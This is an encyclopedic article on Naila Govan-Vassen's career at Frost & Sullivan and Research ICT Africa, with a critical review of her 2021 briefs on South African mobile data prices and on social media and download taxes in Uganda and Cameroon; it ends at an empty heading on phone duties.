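# Naila Govan-Vassen: Career and Policy Work at Research ICT Africa

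## From telecoms market analyst to deputy director of Research ICT Africa

Naila Govan-Vassen is the Deputy Director of Research ICT Africa (RIA), a non-profit in Cape Town that researches digital policy and regulation in Africa. (ICT stands for information and communication technology.) She joined RIA in 2019 from Frost & Sullivan, a market research and consulting company, where she was a telecoms market analyst. At RIA she has mostly worked in management, first of grants and research projects and later of the organisation itself. She has published fairly little research, mainly three policy briefs that she co-wrote in 2021 on mobile data prices and taxes on internet use. Africa Portal's *Naila Govan-Vassen* lists the briefs with their dates and co-authors.

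### Research ICT Africa

RIA studies who in Africa has access to phones and the internet, what they pay for it, and how governments regulate the businesses and technologies involved. Its stated vision is digital equality and "data justice", which means fairness in how people are represented and treated, and in who benefits, when companies and governments collect and use data about them. Research ICT Africa's *Projects* lists the After Access surveys of phone and internet use, an index of mobile prices, a study of ICT use by people with disabilities in South Africa, several projects on information during elections, and a 2026 conference on justice in AI governance.

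Much of this work is for governments and international organisations. Research ICT Africa lists the African Development Bank, the World Bank, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union among the bodies that have commissioned its work. It has also given technical assistance to the governments of Mauritius, Namibia and South Africa, including South Africa's Treasury, Competition Commission and communications regulator. It trains regulators, and teaches postgraduates through the University of Cape Town.

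Research ICT Africa's donors include Canada's International Development Research Centre, the Swedish development agency SIDA, the Open Society Foundation, Mozilla, the Shuttleworth Foundation and the Gates Foundation. The Gates Foundation's *Research ICT Africa* (2021) records a grant of $2,999,490, committed in October 2021, for research and surveys on digital inclusion and inequality, with a major focus on gender. The grant runs for 62 months, to about the end of 2026, and averages roughly $580,000 a year. Managing grants and accounting for the money have been a large part of Govan-Vassen's job.

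Alison Gillwald founded RIA and led it until 2025. On Think Tanks' *Research ICT Africa*, an entry in a directory of think tanks, puts the founding in 2009, which is also the year in RIA's company registration number. RIA itself speaks of more than two decades under Gillwald, so the work presumably began before the company did. (The same entry has Mlamli Booi as RIA's leader from 2023 to 2025. RIA's own announcements have Gillwald as Executive Director up to the handover, and they are the better authority on who ran the place.)

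In January 2025 the board chose Pria Chetty, who had worked for over 20 years in digital policy, regulation and technology law, to succeed Gillwald after a six-month handover (Research ICT Africa, 2025). Chetty formally became Executive Director on 1 July (Research ICT Africa, *Pria Chetty assumes role of Executive Director from 1 July*, 2025), and Gillwald gave up all executive functions but stayed on as a Distinguished Fellow. Under Chetty, Research ICT Africa appointed Kola Ijasan, a former associate professor at the University of the Witwatersrand, as Research Director. Chetty and Ijasan are the two executives Govan-Vassen now works with.

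### Frost & Sullivan

Govan-Vassen has a Bachelor of Business Science in Marketing, though her Research ICT Africa staff profile doesn't give the university or year. The profile gives her last title at Frost & Sullivan as Senior Industry Analyst in the ICT sector, but no dates for her time there. The job covered market analysis, regulatory frameworks and strategic advice across several regions.

Two press releases show that she was at the company by November 2013 and still there in February 2014. Both list her as an Industry Analyst, without the "Senior", so she was probably promoted later.

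The first release, *High Demand for Data Services Propels Broadband Market in Southern Africa* (2013), advertised a report on broadband in the region that Frost & Sullivan sold by subscription. The company estimated Mozambique's broadband revenues at $78.3 million in 2012 and forecast $146.5 million for 2017, which is growth of about 13% a year. For Namibia, the only other country with figures in the release, it forecast growth from $51.1 million to $78.8 million over the same period, or about 9% a year.

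Govan-Vassen gave a different explanation for each market. In Mozambique, she pointed to Movitel, a third mobile operator, which had entered with lower prices than its competitors and was targeting rural areas and people on low incomes. In Namibia, the market for voice calls was saturated, and operators had turned to data for new revenue. Fixed-line companies there had also started selling mobile services, so fixed-line and mobile operators increasingly competed for the same customers.

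The Movitel explanation follows standard competition reasoning, in which a newcomer undercuts the existing operators and people who could not afford the old prices start to buy. It is plausible, but Frost & Sullivan published no prices or subscriber numbers with it, so it is impossible to tell how much of the growth Movitel caused. Frost & Sullivan also credited smartphones, social media, and new submarine cables that it expected to make bandwidth cheaper in the long run. The obstacles it named were an unreliable power supply, which was pushing up operators' costs, and high levels of poverty and illiteracy.

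In her 2013 market research, she advised companies to make their products more distinctive, offer faster internet, raise "digital awareness" and develop devices for rural customers. At RIA, she returned to the effect of competition on prices in the 2021 brief on South African mobile data, this time for policymakers.

The second release concerns regulators more directly. In February 2014 Frost & Sullivan gave a technology award to Global Voice Group, which sells monitoring systems to telecoms regulators and tax authorities, and Govan-Vassen praised the company in the release.

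Regulators usually raise their income by charging each operator a percentage of the revenue it declares. An operator can underpay by declaring too little, and a regulator with no data of its own is unlikely to notice. According to Frost & Sullivan's *Global Voice Group's Governance Technologies Aid Regulators of Different Countries*, Global Voice Group's main product for Africa gathers data from all the mobile, fixed and internet networks in a country and processes them centrally, so the regulator can check operators' declarations against an independent record. Other products draw up invoices from signalling data (the messages that networks exchange to set up and bill calls) and detect bypass fraud, in which someone disguises an international call as a local one to avoid the higher charge. Frost & Sullivan named nine African countries where the technology was in use, including Ghana, Senegal,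 Tanzania and Rwanda.

Govan-Vassen said that Global Voice Group designed its technology around each country's regulatory requirements. She said its tools helped both operators and regulators to "optimise the revenues" of the industry, and that the tools "guarantee transparency and efficiency in international gateway monitoring". An international gateway is the point where international calls enter or leave a country's networks.

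"Guarantee" is a strong word, and the published evidence does not support it. Frost & Sullivan gave no figure for the revenue that any of the nine governments had recovered. Nor did the winner in its own announcement of 26 February, where Global Voice Group (2014) reused Govan-Vassen's sentences almost word for word. The idea that operators gain is also odd at first sight, since an operator that had been under-declaring would end up paying more. (There is something in it, though: bypass fraud costs operators money as well as governments.)

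Global Voice Group argued that it had no potential conflict of interest because it sold only to governments and regulators, never to the operators it monitored. Frost & Sullivan added that regulators paid nothing upfront, but neither company explained how Global Voice Group was paid after that. If its fee depended on the revenue it uncovered, it would have had a stake in its own findings even without selling to operators.

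Both documents are company publicity, and the second is weaker as independent judgement because Frost & Sullivan was promoting its own award. The company said that its analysts pick winners by comparing market participants, using interviews and secondary research, but it published no comparison between Global Voice Group and any rival. *Engineering News*, a South African trade publication, ran the text labelled as supplied copy. The quotations are good evidence of what Govan-Vassen worked on and what she was willing to say publicly as Frost & Sullivan's analyst, but weaker evidence of what she would have written independently.

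### Research manager, operations director, deputy director

Govan-Vassen became RIA's Research Manager in 2019. RIA's profile does not separate the duties of her successive posts, but some clearly belong to research management: handling complex grants, coordinating the After Access surveys, and working with the finance and research teams to keep projects accountable and compliant.

One example of this work is a project on internet use in Rwanda, which ran from May 2019 to March 2021. Rwanda's government had made internet access a priority and had a strong formal commitment to gender equality, yet the After Access survey of 2017/18 found very low internet use and the widest gap between men and women of any African country surveyed. The project, described in Research ICT Africa's *Understanding Low Internet Penetration Rates and High Gender Disparity in Internet Access*, investigated why. The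 Association for Progressive Communications commissioned it as part of its Feminist Internet Research Network, with support from Canada's International Development Research Centre.

Araba Sey led the project. Feminist Internet Research Network's *Research ICT Africa (RIA)* lists Govan-Vassen as one of five team members, with Sey, Gillwald, Mariama Deen-Swarray and Chenai Chair. The final report, Research ICT Africa's *Gender norms, gendered work and intersectional digital inequalities in Rwanda* (2021), also lists her as its contact and gives her title as Research Manager. RIA did not record who wrote what, so the conclusions cannot be attributed to her in particular.

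The team combined the 2017 survey with focus groups held in 2020. In Rwanda, about 12% of men and 4.8% of women used the internet, a gap that RIA put at 62%. RIA also gave 62% as the gap in mobile phone ownership, but 60.4% of men and 37.2% of women owned phones, which is a gap of 38% on the measure it used for the internet. Women earned less on average and tended to depend on male partners for money. Many did unpaid work at home, which took up their time and kept them away from workplaces where they might have had internet access and learned to use it. The team concluded that good infrastructure and relatively low data prices would not close the gap by themselves. Its recommendations included more education and employment for women, measures to recognise the value of unpaid domestic work, and licensing experiments to let in smaller and cheaper network operators.

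COVID-19 kept RIA's researchers out of Rwanda, and the University of Rwanda's Centre of Gender Studies managed the logistics and facilitated the focus groups. Government approval came late and left little time for fieldwork. Community leaders recruited the participants without reporting how they chose them, so RIA could not rule out selection bias. Three years also separated the survey from the focus groups. RIA acknowledged these problems in the report. They mainly affect the evidence on how power works inside households, which comes from the focus groups. The survey's finding that women were far less likely to be online does not depend on the focus groups.

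Govan-Vassen moved up to Operations Director in 2023, a post concerned more with the systems that supported all of RIA's studies than with any one study. RIA credits her with developing its governance frameworks, operational systems and project management structures. She also dealt with funders and oversaw research programmes spanning several countries.

She was promoted to Deputy Director after Sey decided to step down from that role. Research ICT Africa's announcement, *Naila Govan-Vassen promoted to Deputy Director*, is undated, but RIA's *News* dates it 1 January 2026. RIA did not specify the day she took up the post.

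The deputy director's job is broader than her previous one and includes strategic planning, building partnerships with funders and collaborators, and aligning RIA's research, policy work and operations. She keeps executive oversight of the multi-country research programmes, while Ijasan, as Research Director, has spoken of building the research agenda. Chetty said that Govan-Vassen's institutional knowledge put her in a position to "co-lead" RIA, which suggests that she has a real share in running it. RIA wrote both the profile and the announcement, so their titles and dates are more reliable than their praise, which includes words common on such pages, like "cornerstone", which appears in both.

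In a short comment on her promotion, Govan-Vassen said she wanted to strengthen the organisation's foundations, support innovation and help RIA grow sustainably "while remaining true to our mission and values". She did not mention any specific digital policy issue.

She is studying for an MBA at the University of Edinburgh while working at RIA. Her RIA profile lists no talks, panels or conference papers, and no public event listing appears to name her as a speaker. Gillwald and Chetty have been the organisation's public voices, and Govan-Vassen's policy views are easiest to find in the 2021 briefs.

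## Mobile data prices and competition in South Africa

In *Covid-19, pricing regulation and big player profitability*, an eight-page Research ICT Africa policy brief from December 2021, Govan-Vassen, Tapiwa Chinembiri and Mpho Moyo argued that South Africa's two largest mobile operators, Vodacom and MTN, could afford to charge less for data. Both had cut their prices in 2020 under pressure from a regulator and had stayed very profitable. The brief lists Moyo first and Govan-Vassen last, but the suggested citation on Research ICT Africa's website lists Govan-Vassen first and uses a different title, so it is unclear who led the work.

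### The Competition Commission's inquiry

The Competition Commission, South Africa's competition authority, opened an inquiry into data prices in August 2017 after persistent public complaints. It published its conclusions in December 2019. According to its *Completion of the Data Services Market Inquiry* (2019), prepaid data was expensive by international standards, and South Africa had slipped further behind the rest of Africa because operators elsewhere were cutting advertised prices. People who bought small bundles also paid several times as much per megabyte as people who bought large ones. The Commission called this pricing "anti-poor" and said the operators had offered no convincing evidence that costs explained it.

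Vodacom and MTN objected to the international comparisons. They said that costs, network quality and access to spectrum (the radio frequencies that governments license to mobile operators) differ between countries, and that promotions bring the price people pay below the advertised one. The Commission replied that both companies operate in several African countries and have detailed cost and quality figures for each, yet neither had used them to show that such differences explained the price gap.

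The Commission gave the two companies two months to agree to substantial price cuts, especially on monthly prepaid bundles, where it saw room for reductions of 30% to 50%. Otherwise they would face prosecution, Gilbert (2019) reported in *SA Competition Commission Forcing MTN & Vodacom to Cut Data Prices*. The Commission also wanted 30-day bundles smaller than 500 MB to cost no more per megabyte than the 500 MB bundle. All operators were to offer everyone a basic "lifeline" amount of data and free access to educational and public-service websites.

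Vodacom cut the price of its monthly 1 GB bundle from 149 rand to 99 rand on 1 April 2020, a fall of 34%, and MTN soon did the same. In the third quarter of 2021, MTN lowered its price to 85 rand, bringing its total reduction to 43%.

### The argument for further cuts

The cuts did not noticeably hurt either company. MTN's South African data revenue grew by 15.3% in 2020, to R14.6 billion, because the increase in data use outweighed the fall in price. Traffic on its network rose by 70% while its effective price per megabyte fell by 32.9%, which implies revenue growth of roughly 14% (1.70 × 0.671 ≈ 1.14).

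Profit margins held up too. MTN's EBITDA margin (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortisation, as a share of revenue) was 39% in 2020. Vodacom's was 41.8% in the year to March 2020 and 40.1% the year after. Govan-Vassen and her co-authors compared these with about 10% in retail and 20% in tourism before the pandemic. The two operators together had 73.3% of mobile subscribers, and both were still gaining customers.

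If a company can cut the price of a standard product by a third and keep a margin near 40%, the old price probably reflected weak competition more than cost. Competition also appeared weak in 2015, when Telkom, a smaller operator, cut the price of its 1 GB bundle by 45% to R99 and Vodacom and MTN did not change theirs.

The paper called for further price cuts to bring poorer people online, and for more spectrum and regulated wholesale access to strengthen competition. New operators need spectrum to enter the market, and existing ones can use it to carry more data. Wholesale regulation would require the dominant operators to let smaller rivals use their networks on reasonable terms, so that a rival could sell data nationally without first building masts everywhere. ICASA, the communications regulator, had already found retail competition ineffective and favoured wholesale remedies in a 2019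 discussion document, according to the Competition Commission's *Submission on the market inquiry into mobile broadband services*.

### How the RAMP Index ranks countries

The international evidence came from the RAMP Index, RIA's quarterly comparison of prepaid mobile prices across African countries. RIA's Onkokame Mothobi described the method in *Visualisation and mapping does not compensate for poor data* (2019). RIA collects operators' advertised prepaid prices and finds the cheapest way to buy a fixed amount of data for a fixed period, following rules set by the International Telecommunication Union. If a plan lasts 15 days, RIA counts it twice to fill a month. It then converts the result into dollars and ranks each country by its cheapest operator.

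Reported prices vary greatly depending on which data packages are compared. A ranking by the company Cable put South Africa's cheapest gigabyte at $0.71 in late 2018, apparently because it counted a weekly Vodacom offer that worked only between 11:00 and 17:00. RIA's figure for an ordinary monthly gigabyte was $6.99.

In the third quarter of 2021, MTN sold the cheapest gigabyte of mobile data in South Africa, at R85 ($5.78). The cheapest gigabyte cost $1.51 in Tanzania and $0.68 in Sudan. Even among the 14 countries in the comparison where MTN or Vodacom operated, South Africa was only the tenth cheapest.

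The authors acknowledged that RIA does not adjust the index for quality. MTN's cheap Sudanese service reportedly had weak connections and limited coverage, while Vodacom and MTN had consistently done best in RIA's past quality assessments. Part of the price gap therefore reflects a better network, but the index does not measure how much.

In Research ICT Africa's *Despite reduction in mobile data tariffs, data still expensive in South Africa* (2020), Chinembiri explained why the 34% cuts had not improved the country's position in the index, which ranks each country by its cheapest operator. Telkom and Cell C, the fourth operator, already sold a gigabyte for R100, so the lowest price in the country fell by just R1, and South Africa stayed 33rd of 46. The index is useful for finding the best available offer, but it did not reflect a large saving for most of the country's subscribers.

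A single operator's tariff can also change a country's price ranking sharply. Mauritania was among the most expensive countries in 2021, at $9.87. By the end of 2025, one operator's offer had made it the cheapest of 44, at $0.51, according to Research ICT Africa's *RAMP index insights* (2026). RIA warns that exchange rates can shift the rankings even when local prices have not changed.

South Africa would have ranked roughly 16th of 32 instead of 25th if RIA had included Rain, a data-only operator that launched in 2017. According to ICASA, Rain charged R50 (then about $3.50) for a gigabyte at the end of 2018, while MTN and Vodacom charged R149. RIA left Rain out because the operator mainly covered the big cities. That is defensible for a national comparison, but many people in cities had a cheaper option than the index shows.

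The 2021 brief also has careless errors. It ranks South Africa both 34th and 35th of 47 countries, but 35th is right because its own chart shows 12 more expensive countries. It dates the price cut to R99 to the second quarter of 2020 in some places and the second quarter of 2021 in others. Chinembiri's earlier brief confirms 2020. The worst error is the claim that South Africa had the most expensive mobile data in the region, since Botswana ($6.27), Eswatini ($6.80) and Namibia ($10.86) were all more expensive in the same chart.

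### Could the operators afford it?

The comparison of profit margins is weaker than it looks because EBITDA leaves out depreciation and amortisation, which spread the cost of masts, equipment and licences over several years. These are some of a mobile operator's biggest costs, whereas a supermarket's biggest cost is its stock, which EBITDA does include. An operator with four times a retailer's EBITDA margin may therefore be less than four times as profitable after all costs are deducted.

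The Competition Commission had a better measure, estimating that Vodacom's South African prices had exceeded its costs by an average of 20% to 25% over six years, after allowing for a fair return on the capital invested. It considered this enough for a *prima facie* case of excessive pricing. MTN's mark-up was positive but lower. The estimate covered voice as well as data, and the years before the 2020 cuts, so it cannot show how much room for further cuts remained by the end of 2021. But it supports the authors' general point, more strongly for Vodacom than for MTN.

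A harder problem is that the companies' results don't show how much of their growth came from lower prices, because other things changed at the same time. South Africa went into lockdown on 27 March 2020, five days before Vodacom's cut, and millions of people suddenly needed data for work, school and shopping. ICASA also lent operators extra spectrum for the emergency, which, according to the paper, made MTN's growth possible.

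In the year to March 2019, before the pandemic, Vodacom halved the rates it charged customers who had used up their bundles. Data traffic rose by 35.6%, but data revenue grew by only 3.9%. Cheaper data probably leads people to use more of it, but the extra use may not normally bring in as much money as it did for MTN in 2020. A further cut could still have been affordable, but it might have reduced profits.

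Price differences between countries do not prove overcharging. Chinembiri's 2020 brief listed licence and spectrum fees, taxes, terrain, power supply and import duties among the possible explanations, and he said that only proper costing studies could determine their effect.

### After the brief

ICASA held the spectrum auction in March 2022, after legal disputes had delayed it several times. Six bidders won spectrum, according to BuddeComm's *South Africa Telecoms Market Report* (2026). The authors had expected the new spectrum to allow more competition and lower prices.

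A 2023 RIA paper, *Unintended consequences of cost to communicate regulation* (Moyo, Makumbirofa and Gillwald), argued that forcing Vodacom and MTN to cut prices had strengthened both companies. Low prices had been the smaller operators' only advantage. After April 2020, Vodacom and MTN charged R99 for a gigabyte while Telkom and Cell C charged R100, so few people had a reason to choose the weaker networks. Vodacom's share of market revenue had since grown by 3% and MTN's by 2%, and both smaller companies were in talks about mergers or sales. Moyo and colleagues blamed ICASA for failing to regulate wholesale access. The 2021 brief, which Mpho Moyo also co-wrote, had supported price cuts together with wholesale regulation, but South Africa got only the price cuts.

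By September 2023, Vodacom and MTN had about 76% of subscribers, excluding Rain's, according to MyBroadband figures cited in iMobility's *Competition Analysis Report*. Telkom's share had slipped slightly over the previous nine months, and Cell C had lost more than a fifth of its subscribers. These figures do not support Vodacom's earlier claim to ICASA that competition was strong and that Telkom was winning customers mainly from Vodacom and MTN.

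Rain's entry is the best-studied example of a new competitor's effect on the market. When Rain launched, RIA's Mothobi told the Mail & Guardian that the four established operators would have to respond to its prices. In *The Impact of Entry on Competition*, Motaung (2021) checked whether they did by comparing prices for 1 GB and 5 GB bundles from 2016 to 2019. Motaung found no obvious response in standard prices, but operators competed hard through promotions for particular groups of customers, such as heavy users of social media. Rain's arrival helped those customers but did not lower data prices overall.

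iMobility's report, which ICASA hosts on its website, covers the same ground, but it is not an independent second study. It reuses much of Motaung's text and changes some of the dates, at one point moving Rain's launch to 2021. It does give useful detail on the promotions: within about six months of Rain's launch, MTN had cut its WhatsApp bundles from R156 to R20 per gigabyte and Vodacom from R150 to R30. Someone who only wanted WhatsApp did very well out of this. Someone who needed to search for jobs or send email still paid the ordinary price.

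Motaung's data end before the 2020 price cuts, so they cannot be used to test the 2021 predictions about the auction. Later prices are more useful for that. The table combines RIA's 2020 prices for a standard 1GB monthly bundle with those from ICASA (2025).

| | Vodacom | MTN | Cell C | Telkom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before April 2020 | R149 | R149 | R100 | R100 |
| After the April 2020 cuts | R99 | R99 | R100 | R100 |
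| First half of 2025 | R95 (for 1.5 GB) | R80 | R85 | R79 (valid for longer than a month) |

MTN cut the price of its monthly 1 GB bundle by R69 between early 2020 and 2025, and R64 of that cut came before the auction. Adjusted for inflation, the later prices fell further than these figures suggest, but nothing like the 2020 drop followed the auction. The Competition Commission has said that all four operators cut the price of their 1 GB bundles by over 30% after its inquiry (TechAfrica News, *Competition Commission Flags Fibre Price Hikes Despite Stable Mobile Data*, 2025). That fits Vodacom and MTN, but Telkom's cut was only 21% measured from early 2020.

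Small bundles are still poor value. In 2025 MTN charged R10 for 40 MB, or R0.25 per megabyte, about three times the per-megabyte price of its 1 GB bundle. The Commission had objected to this pattern in 2019.

Virtual operators, which sell mobile services under their own brands over another company's network, have offered much cheaper data. In the first half of 2025, Old Mutual Connect sold a gigabyte with no expiry date for R45. In the second half, two newer companies, Asuer Connect and Sakeng Mobile, charged R35 and R40, less than half of Cell C's price, according to ICASA (2026). Because these companies depend on access to existing networks, their prices give some support to the argument that such access can make data cheaper. Their effect depends on how many people use them, and all virtual operators together had just 1.9% of subscribers, according to the 2021 brief.

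South Africa's ranking in Africa for mobile data prices has barely changed. ITWeb's Admire Moyo reported in *Data prices ease, but affordability gap persists* (2026) that the Competition Commission ranked it 31st of 45 countries for the price of a gigabyte.

New competitors have lowered prices in parts of the market through promotions and virtual operators, but there is little sign that they forced down the big networks' standard prices. The largest cut followed a threat of prosecution. The government is more positive. In February 2026, allAfrica reported that the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, credited both competition and intervention for lower prices and said operators had needed time to use their new spectrum. ICASA had not yet measured the auction's full effect. In September it announced an inquiry into whether people can afford telecoms services, then withdrew the notice and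 issued a revised one at the end of the month. TechCentral expects any findings in 2027 at the earliest.

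## Taxes on social media, app downloads and mobile money

Govan-Vassen's other two briefs of 2021 are about taxes that make going online more expensive. *COVID-19 exposes the contradictions of social media taxes in Africa* (Ahmed, Chinembiri and Govan-Vassen, March 2021) asked governments to remove their taxes on social media, phones and mobile money. *OTT tax and data prices during Covid-19 in Cameroon* (Chinembiri and Govan-Vassen, September 2021) predicted that a tax on app downloads would fail. Govan-Vassen is the last author listed on both briefs, which don't specify who wrote what.

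### The argument of the March brief

Shamira Ahmed and her co-authors started from a contradiction. During lockdowns, governments used Facebook and WhatsApp to share health advice, even though several of them taxed people for using those services. Many governments also recommended mobile money, which people send and store through a phone account, as a safer alternative to cash, while continuing to tax it.

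The authors listed measures in four countries. From July 2018 Uganda charged 200 shillings a day for access to over-the-top (OTT) services, which are internet services from companies other than the network operator. It also introduced a 1% tax on mobile money transactions. A 2019 law in Cameroon required operators to pay 200 CFA francs ($0.35) for each foreign app their customers downloaded. Tanzania charged bloggers and online broadcasters up to $900 to operate. Zambia proposed a levy of 30 ngwee ($0.03) a day on internet calls but had not implemented it.

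These measures are quite different, and only Uganda had a daily social media tax that people actually had to pay. The paper also states that all digital transactions were taxable in all four countries, but its table lists a mobile money tax only for Uganda.

At their exchange rate, Uganda's levy was $0.054 a day, or $1.62 (6,000 shillings) over 30 days. The average Ugandan phone subscriber spent 10,500 shillings a month on calls, texts, data and access taxes together, according to Daniel Mwesigwa, writing for the internet policy group CIPESA.

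The brief's economic argument concerns excise, a tax on a particular good or service. Ahmed and her co-authors said that governments usually reserve excise for goods, such as tobacco and petrol, that harm other people and for which demand barely changes with price. They argued that social media meets neither condition.

Either of the two conditions can justify an excise tax on its own. If demand barely responds to price, a tax raises money without changing behaviour much, and if a product harms others, a fall in its use is itself a benefit. The authors therefore had to show that social media met neither condition. They cited earlier research for this but gave no estimate of how demand responds to price. President Yoweri Museveni claimed that social media did harm, and Mwesigwa quotes him on the "opinions, prejudices [and] insults" of its users. Insults can hurt people, but the levy was the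 same for someone who used WhatsApp only to talk to customers.

The levy was also regressive. Everyone who paid it was charged the same amount, so it took a larger share of income from poorer people. People who were offline did not pay it directly, but it still affected some of them. *Impacts of Social Media Taxation in Africa* (Thakur, 2019) drew on interviews and focus groups with over 80 people in Uganda, Tanzania and Zambia. In one Ugandan group, women on low incomes said they often paid for their children to be online even when they were not online themselves.

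Ahmed and her co-authors also claimed that such taxes can reduce both internet use and government revenue, and that repressive governments use them as censorship. Raising revenue and censoring critics are conflicting aims, since a government can't collect the tax from people it has driven off social media. But a government that dislikes its online critics may be content with either result.

### The case for taxing users

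Governments had reasons besides censorship for these taxes. They needed revenue, and some argued that taxable income from calls and texts was moving to internet apps, as Analysys Mason's *Impact of Taxation on Social Media in Africa* (2019) noted. Facebook paid for that report, which opposed the taxes. The big platforms were abroad, whereas mobile operators were local, few in number and already charging the people who would pay the tax. In Uganda, MTN and Airtel accounted for about 40% of excise duty in 2019/20, according to the Uganda Communications Commission's *Impact of the Current Telecommunications Taxation Policy on the Communications Sector* (2026).

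Watchdog Uganda also reported a complaint about fairness, that people paid tax on ordinary calls but not on WhatsApp calls. This is partly right, since airtime carried a 12% excise duty and data did not, although data buyers already paid 18% value added tax (VAT). But that is an argument for taxing data at the same rate as airtime, not for a flat charge for each day on social media.

RIA had already proposed an alternative. Ahmed and Gillwald's *Multifaceted challenges of digital taxation in Africa* (2020) favoured taxing global platforms in the countries where they earn revenue, even if they have no office there. Uganda introduced a 5% tax of this kind on foreign digital companies in July 2023. Global Voices' *A look into Uganda's digital services tax* (2023) reported an advocate's claim that the companies would bear all of the tax. That is optimistic, since companies can pass it on to customers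 by raising prices.

### Did Ugandans go offline?

Uganda's government expected the social media tax to raise 284 billion shillings a year. It collected 49.5 billion in the first year, a shortfall of 83%. Someone who paid the tax every day for a year would have paid 73,000 shillings, so the total equals what about 680,000 daily users would have paid. Uganda had 18.5 million internet subscriptions when the tax began.

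This was a bad result, but it does not prove the claim by Ahmed and her co-authors that the tax lowered government revenue overall. Analysys Mason reported a 29.1% fall in receipts over the first three months, but those receipts came from the new tax, which had previously raised nothing. Overall revenue would have fallen only if Uganda lost more in other taxes, such as VAT on data, than it gained from the new one. Receipts from the new tax also rose in the second year, from $13.5 million to $16.3 million.

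The number of internet users in Uganda fell by 15.7%, or about 3 million, in the first three months of the social media tax. CIPESA's *Social Media Tax Cuts Ugandan Internet Users by Five Million* reported a larger loss, with the share of people online dropping from 47% to 35%. By one measure, internet use had recovered by December 2020, when Uganda had 21.4 million active subscriptions, more than before the tax. The number might have grown faster without the tax, and the pandemic gave people new reasons to get online.

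Many people avoided the tax by using a virtual private network (VPN), which hides from the operator which services a person uses. In a survey by Pollicy, a group that campaigned for free social media, 56% of respondents said they paid the tax and 38% said they used VPNs. VPN use helps explain the low revenue from the tax, but it cannot by itself explain the fall in internet subscriptions, because people still need data to use a VPN. Free Wi-Fi is a more plausible explanation for that fall, since people who relied on it could stay online without buying data.

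The most careful evidence comes from *Taxing dissent* (Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld, 2019). They compared Twitter use in Uganda with a weighted mix of other African countries, mainly Ghana, Kenya and Rwanda, where use had followed a similar path before the tax. They estimated that the tax cut the number of active Twitter users by 13%. Among people without an Apple device, a rough sign of lower income, the fall was 17%. The study used only tweets with a location attached. People who kept posting such tweets through VPNs would probably still have appeared in the data, so the result looks like a real drop in use. The study covers only the short run, and Twitter users are not typical Ugandans.

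A later Pollicy survey suggests that heavy use stayed lower. Of 1,188 respondents in four urban areas, 36.4% had used social media more than ten times a day before the tax and 12.3% did when surveyed, according to Tech Jaja's *How is Uganda's social media tax impacting citizens two years later*. People don't remember very reliably how often they opened an app years earlier, but the drop is large.

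This evidence doesn't establish how strongly demand responds to price. One Ugandan quoted in DW's *One year of social media tax* said the levy came on top of the 1,000 shillings a day they spent on data, which makes it a 20% price rise. If that was typical, a 13% fall in users would be proportionally smaller than the price rise, so demand would be inelastic. This comparison is very rough, but it supports the March brief less than the headlines about millions of lost users do.

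The Uganda Communications Commission's 2026 study does not help much. It gives the price elasticity of data as −0.16, which would normally mean that a 1% price rise reduces use by 0.16%. The consultants concluded that demand responds to price, but an elasticity of −0.16 would mean that it barely does. The figure is also not a true elasticity, because they divided the raw change in data traffic by the raw change in price instead of comparing percentage changes. Their survey of 992 people produced a positive figure, 0.743, meaning that people who faced higher prices used more data. Differences in income may explain that result, and it is not good evidence about what a tax would do.

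The tax seems to have backfired as censorship at first. Boxell and Steinert-Threlkeld found that protests and riots rose by 47% relative to the comparison countries, though they could not rule out other causes. J-PAL's *The Impact of Social Media Access on Political Support in Uganda* describes a later experiment with 1,389 Ugandans, in which subsidised access reduced support for Museveni's ruling party among people who had previously backed it. During the January 2021 election, the government ordered operators to block social media and then shut down the internet for four days.

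### Uganda after the social media tax

In July 2021, Uganda replaced the levy with a 12% excise duty on data, exempting medical and education services. Users cannot avoid this tax with a VPN, and it also applies to people who don't use Facebook.

The new duty costs light users less than the old levy did. Someone who spent 1,000 shillings a day on data would pay up to 120 shillings more under the duty, compared with 200 under the levy. Heavy users pay more. One customer of the internet provider Roke Telkom reported that a monthly bundle would rise from 250,000 shillings to 280,000, an increase five times as large as a month of the old levy. MTN and Airtel said they would absorb the duty at first, according to ITWeb Africa's *Uganda enforces a new 12% excise duty tax on data bundles*.

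The mobile money tax has lasted longer. The March brief gave only the original rate of 1% on all transactions, but by February 2019 Uganda was charging 0.5%, and only on withdrawals, according to Global Voices' *Uganda's social media tax is leaving people disconnected* (2019). The withdrawal tax was still in force in July 2026, when allAfrica's *New Telecom Taxes Renew Debate Over Whether Uganda Is Taxing Financial Inclusion* (2026) reported a new 10% tax on telecom agents' commissions. Industry representatives said many agents were already passing the new tax on to customers.

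The Uganda Communications Commission, the country's regulator, now agrees with much of what Ahmed and her co-authors wanted. It recommended cutting the data duty from 12% to 5% and VAT on data from 18% to 14%, and proposed no tax on mobile money withdrawals between 5,000 and 1 million shillings, according to allAfrica's *UCC Suggests Reforms to Lower Taxes On Digital Transactions* (2026). Muto (2026) reported in *ICT ministry, communication stakeholders call for affordable internet, smartphone taxes* that in August 2026 the ICT ministry expected to take a policy paper on phone and internet taxes to Cabinet. The 12% duty was still in place on 25 November, when members of parliament asked the government to reassess it (Uganda Online, *Government Moves to Tighten Oversight on Telecom Data Billing and Bundle Expiry*, 2026).

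### Cameroon's download tax

In the September brief, Chinembiri and Govan-Vassen used the RAMP Index to track the price of a gigabyte of data in Cameroon from 2016 to 2020. They wrote that it fell from 8,000 CFA francs to 2,000, but the higher figure was the price at Viettel, then the most expensive operator, so the lowest price fell by much less. Orange cut its price from 3,000 francs to 2,000 in the third quarter of 2018 to match MTN, and Camtel followed in 2019. The lowest price then stayed at 2,000 francs until the end of 2020. Chinembiri and Govan-Vassen blamed weak competition and regulation. They noted that promotions during the pandemic gave people more data for their money, but the index does not count these promotions.

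A charge of 200 francs per app was a tenth of the price of a gigabyte. The authors expected it to leave people with less to spend on data, so demand would fall, operators would earn less and the government would end up with less tax from the sector. They concluded that the tax was unlikely to succeed.

Cameroon's download tax had failed before the brief was published. In October 2020, TechCabal covered the download charge and a new system for collecting phone duties in an article titled *Cameroon's strange and short-lived phone tax law*. The government had suspended both because it lacked a suitable way to collect them, according to Nairobi Law Monthly's *Expanding taxation in the telecoms sector*. Eleven months later, Chinembiri and Govan-Vassen did not mention the suspension and wrote that consumers were "still smarting" from the tax. Their forecast about demand was never properly tested.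 The flat price series cannot test it either, because the price had stopped changing before the tax law.

Cameroon is still trying to tax downloads. According to PwC's *Cameroon, Republic of*, since January 2025 it has charged a 10% customs duty on imported software, including downloaded software, when the importer declares it voluntarily. It is unclear how this could work for an ordinary person installing a free app, since a 10% duty on a price of zero would raise no money.

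### Duties on phones

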